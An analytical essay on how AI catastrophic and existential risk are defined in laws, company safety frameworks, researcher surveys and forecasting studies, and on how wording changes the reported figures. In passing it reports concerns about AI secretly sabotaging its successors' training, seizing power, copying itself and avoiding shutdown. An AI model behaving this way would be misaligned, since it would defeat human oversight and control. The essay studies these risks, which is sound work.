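But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses "severe harm", and there it includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. The company's thresholds for the term therefore differ by a factor of at least 40 in casualties and at least 200 in dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and explains that one exists to meet legal requirements while the other sets out the company's own approach. Someone who reads a single sentence from either document could still easily misunderstand "severe harm".

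Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company declines to adopt a statutory definition and handles SB 53's thresholds in a separate document. The policy's only rough benchmark for the size of a catastrophe is COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by official counts. Anthropic uses it in the part on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of the pandemic.

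Anthropic also worries about sabotage by AI systems that would permanently and greatly raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe". An AI system might do this by secretly tampering with the training of its successors. At the time, the tampering would cause none of the casualties that SB 53 counts. Anthropic's concern is closer to Greaves's definition, which is based on expected value.

The choice of meaning can have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announces that its new model poses almost no catastrophic risk, meaning that the model won't destabilize the world, a regulator who applies the statutory definition could take this as a claim that the model is very unlikely to contribute to an incident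 with 51 casualties. That claim is much harder to support. Anthropic's footnote reduces this danger for readers of its policy, but a press release or an interview may not include the same clarification.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm and applies stricter safeguards to models that could cause severe harm. Its glossary explains both levels by what a model can do, without giving a death toll or dollar figure for either. Two people could therefore agree that a model poses a "significant but not severe" risk while one imagines ten deaths and the other ten thousand.

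The table below orders the definitions by the smallest harm each one covers. It leaves out the EU's "systemic risk" and Google DeepMind's "severe harm" because neither definition gives a number to place it on the scale. The federal definition of "global catastrophic risk" has no number either, but it refers to human civilization, which puts it near the top of the scale.

| Term | Where it appears | Smallest harm that counts | Number of people compared with SB 53 |
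|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses | Same |
| Severe harm | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses | Same, but counts only deaths |
| Critical harm | Separate Illinois bill | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 2 times |
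| Severe harm | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | At least 40 times |
| Catastrophic harm from novel weapons | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 | About 140,000 times |
| Global catastrophic risk | Federal act of 2022 | Significant harm to civilization worldwide | No figure |
| Existential risk | Federal act of 2022 | Human extinction | About 160 million times |

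Forecasting studies often set a global catastrophe at the death of more than 10% of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, or 16 million times the 50 people in SB 53:

(0.10 × 8,000,000,000) / 50 = 16,000,000

The gap is even larger than this, because the forecasters count only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries and can apply when nobody is hurt.

### Why a low threshold suits a law

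A low threshold makes more sense given what these laws punish. The RAISE Act penalizes companies for violations such as failing to publish a safety plan, failing to report an incident or ignoring their own plan. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what the plan has to cover. If it had to cover only events that kill 800 million people, it could omit a nerve gas attack on a subway station, which most voters would expect it to include.

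Legal definitions also need to describe harm that can be proved in court. A state could use hospital records and computer logs to prove that a model helped to injure 60 people in one attack. If a duty applied only to models that could kill a tenth of humanity, the state would have to prove that a particular model could do so, using forecasts on which experts disagree widely. And nobody could enforce the law after human extinction. Compulsory insurance, if legislators ever wanted it, would also need a lower threshold. Insurers already cover billion-dollar losses from hurricanes, but no insurer could pay for the deaths of 800 million people.

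A low threshold can also trigger safeguards early. The protections that stop a model from helping to poison 60 people may also stop it from helping to start a pandemic, and a small attack would give regulators a reason to tighten those protections. A low threshold helps less with an AI takeover, because a system that planned to seize power might not cause any smaller disasters first. The duty to report deceptive models partly addresses this problem.

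The main problem is that one term now covers both 51 injuries and a pandemic, so a company could satisfy the law while giving most of its attention to the smaller risk. OpenAI wanted to avoid this with its high bar. SB 53 allows companies to use several tiers of thresholds in their plans but doesn't require them to. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some definitions every year, including that of "frontier model" but not that of "catastrophic risk".

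### When the legal term enters the public debate

The low threshold causes confusion when someone uses the law's term in an argument about extinction. If a company estimates a 3% chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe in SB 53's sense, and a newspaper reports a "3% risk of AI catastrophe", readers may picture extinction, like the official who heard Anna's 20%. A lobbyist could make the opposite mistake by treating the smallest harm the law covers as typical, arguing that since California defines a catastrophe as 51 injuries, people who warn of AI catastrophe are talking about something no worse than a train crash.

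The two senses can be hard to tell apart in documents from legislative debates. The clearest example is SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill began with paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter by current and former AI company employees that lists human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. The analysis then described the bill as a way to reduce the risk of "catastrophic harms" from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A legislator could reasonably have concluded that "catastrophic harms" meant extinction, although the analysis did not equate the two.

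One discussion of the federal act merges catastrophic and existential risk more explicitly. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reviews the government's first assessment under the act. The assessment's title refers to "global catastrophic risk", which the act defines separately from existential risk. Pielke quotes both definitions near the start, so an attentive reader could correct the headline, but someone who saw only the headline would expect an assessment of threats to humanity's existence.

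The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* summarized SB 315 as requiring companies "to assess catastrophic risks", without giving a figure in that summary. The summary is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the statutory definition has to guess how large the risks are. These examples make misunderstanding easy, but they aren't evidence that it changed anyone's vote, and none of them uses the 50-person threshold to argue that extinction is likely or unlikely.

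Journalists can avoid most of the confusion by stating the legal threshold. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gave the bill's threshold as at least 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage. This is slightly off, since the law requires more than 50 people and counts only serious injuries, but it makes clear that the bill doesn't apply only to the end of the world.

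## Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of their questions

In January 2024, news sites reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts asked about several outcomes broader than extinction alone and gave different wordings to different people, so the survey also shows how much the wording affects the answers.

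The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the full account, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in October 2025. The team had written to everyone they could reach who published in 2022 in six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 to take part.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will eventually exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

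Each person also received one of three questions at random. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control version named a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". About half received the general version, and about a quarter each of the others. Random assignment should produce groups with similar views, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording.

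The table combines these results with the means and sample sizes from the preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
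| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but that can't be right for the loss-of-control version. The median answer to that version was 10%, so at most half of respondents gave a higher answer, and the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

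### A narrower question with higher answers

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. People might also deliberately use AI-designed weapons, for example. The general version includes every case that the loss-of-control version covers, so its probability should be at least as high. But the mean estimate for the loss-of-control version was 3.2 percentage points higher, and the median was twice as high.

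Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard deviations in the preprint, 23 points for the general version and 26 for loss of control, give the standard error of the difference between the means:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The observed gap is about 2.7 times as large. AI Impacts also found a gap in the same direction in 2022, when the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general version. However, only about 160 people answered each question.

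No one gave contradictory answers, because no one saw both versions. As with Tversky and Kahneman's question about a flood caused by an earthquake, naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI. That probability could be higher than the overall probability of extinction or disempowerment without any inconsistency. The vague phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" can't by itself explain the gap, because it appeared in both versions.

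The mean answer to the 100-year version was 1.8 points lower than the mean for the general one. It should be lower, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that respondents expect nearly nine-tenths of the risk to fall within the next century.

The answers to the "extremely bad" question are stranger, because almost the same people also answered the questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. On average, they gave 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome and about 16.6% to extinction or similar disempowerment. Anyone who regards extinction and permanent disempowerment as extremely bad should normally have given an "extremely bad" outcome at least as high a probability.

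The format may explain part of the gap, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give less to each than they would if asked about it alone. The wording may also matter. A respondent could expect humans to lose power permanently and still call the result only "on balance bad", or even good if everyone lived comfortably under AI control. The instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist probably doesn't explain the gap. If people think such machines would make disaster more likely, that assumption should have raised their answers to the "extremely bad" question.

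Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is reasonable for the medians but less so for the means. The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general version rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Depending on which question they used, a journalist could have reported that researchers were becoming less worried or that nothing had changed.

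Another pair of questions in the survey produced a much larger gap. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. Respondents may not have considered these the same event, and the questions leading up to them also differed. Still, the 69-year gap is a reason not to treat any single answer as a precise measure of what researchers believe.

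Surveys can also get different answers when they use the same wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers in which the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### What "e.g." and "or similarly" leave open

The category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" has an example but no threshold for how bad an outcome must be. One person might include a war that kills a billion people, while another might include only outcomes about as bad as extinction.

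"Or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is narrower, since a temporary loss of power doesn't count. But respondents still have to judge how much power humanity must lose for the result to be as severe as extinction. The phrase also doesn't specify who gains the power. Humanity might lose it to AI systems, or most people might lose it to a small group that controls those systems. Respondents would disagree about whether the second case counts, since the small group is human too.

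*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that AI Impacts knew "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so in 2022 it added the questions about extinction and disempowerment to find out whether respondents were thinking of milder disasters. The medians were similar, so Grace and colleagues tentatively infer that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment.

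This inference has some support, but comparing the probabilities reveals little about what respondents had in mind. If they had filled the "extremely bad" category with milder disasters, they should have given it higher probabilities than extinction and disempowerment, and they didn't. On average, though, they gave it a lower probability, which also shouldn't happen if they treated extinction and disempowerment as part of the category.

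Even if the inference is right, it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. Someone who answered 5% may have meant 5% for extinction and almost nothing for disempowerment, or 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment. In the second case, reporting a "5% chance of extinction" would overstate that person's estimate of extinction fivefold.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledged this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that the team had deliberately included outcomes that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people survive. It is therefore unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about problems other than extinction. She also warned that summaries such as "risk of extinction"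 can mislead, particularly if "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

### Who answered, and who objected

In early 2024, several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen.

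The results partly answer both objections. Only the "extremely bad" question asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and it had the lowest mean of the four. The loss-of-control question, which came closest to naming a mechanism, had the highest. The higher answers weren't necessarily better founded. If a short phrase about control can raise the median from 5% to 10%, many respondents probably had no settled estimate, which fits Dietterich's complaint that few of them were doing a careful risk analysis.

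Other critics questioned whether the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has paid for campaigns about existential risk from AI.

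Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Grace wrote in the *FAQ* that this rate is normal for a large survey of specialists, and that a similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

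These replies make it unlikely that worried activists produced the 5% median. Mitchell was right that senior researchers replied less often. Those with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But their answers were similar, with 59% of them putting at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The omission of ethics conferences is harder to dismiss, because no one knows how people at those conferences would have answered.

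A low response rate also weakens the 5% figure more than the comparison between wordings. Even if the respondents differed from other researchers, AI Impacts assigned them to the different wordings at random, so the difference between their answers is still evidence that wording affected this group. Asking for percentages may have raised the answers to every version, a possibility that forecasting studies have tested.

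AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has apparently not published the results. Its FAQ described them as "coming soon" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This suggests that opinion has moved, but some of the difference may again be due to wording, since people can favor a slowdown for reasons unrelated to humanity's long-term future.

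### From the questionnaire to the headline

AI Impacts announced the results on January 4, 2024. Its social media post, which DailyAI reproduced, gave a median of at least 5% for "human extinction or similar". Some news reports also included an outcome other than extinction. VentureBeat, for example, reported that roughly half of the respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of "human extinction or severe disempowerment".

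BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that, according to over 1,500 researchers, superhuman AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. The 1,500 were probably the 58% of respondents who gave *at least* 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The article therefore presented a range of answers about a broad category as one shared estimate of extinction.

IFLScience wrote in its headline that AI could "destroy humanity", and called the 5% medians "mean" predictions. The actual means were 16.2% for the general version of the question and 14.4% for the 100-year version. The article made the outcome sound more definite than the question did, but gave only about a third of the mean probability. Further down, it quoted the full phrase about extinction or severe disempowerment, so readers who got that far could have seen that the question also covered disempowerment.

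The researchers also shortened the wording in their headings. Grace and colleagues put the three questions under "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists them under "Human extinction". Both give the full wording below the heading, but a reporter who copied only the heading could reasonably claim to be using the researchers' own description.

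*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a later survey of experts, changed the label differently. It summarizes the AI Impacts result as about 40% of respondents giving a greater than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". This wording doesn't imply that everyone dies, but it also removes the comparison with extinction. A reader who knows the term from California's SB 53 could think of an accident with 51 serious injuries.

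| Description | Where it appears | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Human extinction or similar" | AI Impacts' announcement | Doesn't mention disempowerment |
| "Human extinction or severe disempowerment" | VentureBeat | No longer requires the disempowerment to be permanent |
| "Human extinction" | Headings by AI Impacts; BroBible | Leaves out disempowerment |
| "Destroy humanity" | IFLScience's headline | Could mean extinction or collapse |
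| "Catastrophic outcomes" | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | No longer compares the outcome with extinction |

These examples show that the relabeling can start with the researchers themselves, and that a new label can make the result sound either more or less alarming. They don't establish how often the relabeling happens.

### Unclear words or unfamiliar ideas?

Severin Field, who wrote *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about "catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both:

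77% + 43% − 100% = 20%

These people may have held consistent views. Someone can think that the danger of flying is overstated and still want aircraft engineers to worry about crashes. Or the respondents may have been thinking of extinction when they called the risks overstated, and of smaller disasters when they said researchers should be concerned. The paper defines artificial general intelligence but not "catastrophic risks", so we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

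The written comments show that respondents had different dangers in mind. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person answered that people expect it to come from rogue AI instead of structural harms that build up slowly, such as fake news and growing inequality. Another considered unethical corporations a more pressing risk than an evil AI. Both could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks even if neither worried about an AI takeover.

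Field proposes a different explanation, that many skeptics don't know the research on AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar respondents were with the term, the less likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated.

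However, that correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, who knew the terms well and were much more worried than the rest. Their profession could explain both their familiarity and their worry. People who are already worried about AI also have more reason to read about safety.

Field also asked participants to read a short passage, usually a warning about technological risk, and then rate the same statements again, but their views hardly changed. This suggests that a little information would not resolve the disagreement, though reading a brief excerpt is not the same as knowing a field. AI Impacts found a similarly modest difference between people who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought little about it. Their median estimates for extinction or similar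 disempowerment were 9% and 5%, respectively.

Defining "catastrophic" would not resolve all the disagreement in Field's survey. Respondents also disagreed about two statements that don't mention catastrophe: 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Familiarity with AI safety concepts may matter more here. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

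### Specialists read the words differently too

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They answered before a summit on the subject. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median was five times that for AI Impacts' general version of the question.

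Most of the difference from the 2023 survey probably comes from who answered. People who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety, and the figures include only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. AI also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys. But the wording may have contributed, because the 2026 question didn't require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction.

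Respondents' comments show that even people with long experience in the field don't share a definition of disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived, which excluded a future in which humans deliberately hand control to a successor species that shares many of those values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. The median of 25% therefore combines estimates of different events.

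### What public figures attach their numbers to

Individual p(doom) figures have the same problem, and the speaker often chooses the outcome as well as the number. In a 2023 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. His range included misuse of AI by people and governments as well as failures of the systems themselves. He was not estimating the chance of extinction, which could be much lower.

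Christiano, whose podcast figures of 50% and 10–20% produced the conflicting headlines, also published a more detailed breakdown in 2023. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years. The last figure has three parts. Takeover contributes 22 points, mass death without a takeover contributes 9, and other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, contribute 15:

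22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

The 20% for mass death overlaps with this total. It combines 11% for takeovers that kill most people with the same 9% for mass death from other causes. Christiano therefore expected only about half of takeovers to kill most of humanity. A list of p(doom) figures could accurately quote him as saying 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, but none of these is his probability of extinction.

Some researchers were more specific in September 2026. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the period as the next ten years. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction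 at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | Not stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | Not stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI |
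| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years |
| Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |

Amodei's and Nanda's figures both start at 10% but refer to different outcomes, as Clara's and Dan's matching answers did in the earlier example. The two extinction figures from 2026 are easier to compare, although the word "could" is ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that it will, which is the more natural reading, or a 10% chance that it will become able to.

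Christiano used different words that month, when he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Readers of the headline could assume that Christiano was predicting extinction. He may have been, if his views had changed since 2023, but loss of control doesn't imply extinction, and he treated takeover and mass death as separate outcomes in his earlier figures.

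Speakers may also choose milder words than their beliefs justify. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". One former employee's account can't show how common this habit is. But if Coxon is right, some people who speak publicly of "catastrophic risk" privately fear extinction, and taking their words literally would exaggerate their disagreement with people who voice that fear openly.

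## Forecasting studies that fix the outcome in advance

Several forecasting studies replace words like "catastrophe" with numerical outcomes, such as fewer than 5,000 people being alive in 2100, so forecasters can't have a milder disaster in mind. This amounts to running Chalmers's elimination test on hundreds of people. If experts disagreed mainly about words, their estimates should converge once they are all estimating the same thing.

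### A tenth of humanity or nearly everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mainly about geopolitics and economics. They worked in teams and could win prizes for well-argued forecasts.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the institute counted as extinction. A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

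| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Both groups had the same definitions in front of them, so different meanings of "catastrophe" can't explain these gaps. Nor did they disagree mainly about whether a catastrophe would go as far as extinction. By 2100, the experts' figure for extinction is 25% of their figure for the smaller disaster, and the superforecasters' is 18%. That step adds a factor of only 1.4 to the gap:

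7.9 ≈ 5.6 × 1.4

The table also shows how much confusion a loose word could have added. Suppose a journalist had asked both groups about an "AI catastrophe" by 2100. If the experts had pictured the deaths of a tenth of humanity and the superforecasters had pictured extinction, they would have answered 12% and 0.38%, a 32-fold gap:

12% / 0.38% = (12% / 2.13%) × (2.13% / 0.38%) ≈ 5.6 × 5.6

As with Elena and Frank, one factor is a real difference and the other comes from the wording, and here they happen to be equally large. If the meanings had been reversed, the answers would have been 3% and 2.13%, and the groups would have seemed to agree.

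The choice of outcome can even change which risk the same forecasters consider worse. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

Although the two groups disagreed about probabilities, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. They differed when the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

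The teams' written arguments were mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have the means and motive to kill so many people. Some doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. That argument counts against extinction much more than it counts against the death of a tenth of humanity.

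Nobody will know for decades which group was more accurate. In the meantime, the institute scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts. The medians for the best fifth of each group were closer together, at 1.82% and 3% for the smaller disaster by 2100. However, the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters may do well at this task because many of them know one another. The forecasts date from a month before ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to what either group believes now.

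### "Existential catastrophe" in dollars and years

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, also covers the project. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

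Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that one of two things had to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years:

- annual world output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or
- the human population stays below 1 million.

This definition is much more precise than "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", but narrower. It excludes a permanent world dictatorship that keeps its economy and population above these limits, and a future in which people live comfortably under the control of AI systems.

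The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the median among skeptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, leaving a 167-fold gap. The size of this gap is weak evidence about experts in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people with opposing views. The more useful finding is that the gap remained after two months of argument about a question with a fixed meaning.

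Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this happens would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

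Participants needed time to understand even this definition. One skeptic began at 0.1% and later raised the estimate, partly because the wording covered a collapse that started before 2100 and ended in extinction much later. The skeptic then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, and put the chance of such a takeover at about 10%. Someone using Ord's definition might have counted those futures and left the estimate at 65%.

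These revisions are small next to a 167-fold gap, but they show that people can read a careful definition and still miss what it includes. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the project's definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

### Separating the outcome from the time horizon

The two groups gave much closer forecasts when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The set included extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being. Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The median concerned participant put the probability of such an outcome at 40%, and the median skeptic put it at 30%.

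This question changed both the outcome and the period, so the result does not show that the groups had agreed all along and had argued only about the word "existential". The two changes can be separated using the report's appendix, which also gives participants' estimates for the wider set of outcomes before 2100.

| Outcome | Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
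| Existential catastrophe | Before 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | Before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6, a factor of 36. Extending the period cuts it by a further factor of 3.5:

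167 ≈ 36 × 3.5 × 1.3

As a ratio, the gap between the two groups shrank mostly because of the wider outcome. In percentage points, the wider outcome increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced it. Ratios better show how differently the two groups see the danger, but percentage points matter more for comparing expected deaths, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% adds far fewer deaths than a rise from 20% to 32%.

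Nobody in the project estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, so we can't tell how much the longer period alone would have narrowed the original gap. A survey after the 2022 tournament provides a partial substitute. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much) arrives by 2070. AI experts gave 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters gave 1% and 3%. The extra century reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 6 to 2.3 without any change in the outcome. However, the survey no longer specified a population below 5,000, and it didn't require AI to be the cause.

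The agreement on the wider set also hides a difference in which outcomes the groups expect. The skeptics' median probabilities for the separate outcomes before 2100 were 6.5% for very low well-being, 1% for a halved population, and less than 0.1% for extinction. The concerned group's were 3%, 5% and 15.5%. Adding medians is crude, and the concerned group's total of 23.5% is well below the 35% they gave when asked about the whole set, but the contrast between the groups is too large to be explained by this. The skeptics put most of their probability on very low well-being, for example under a global surveillance state, and thought it more likely than the concerned group did. The concerned group put most of theirs on extinction.

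The concerned participants and the skeptics also disagreed about disempowerment, though mainly about when it would happen. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants added that this outcome wouldn't necessarily be bad.

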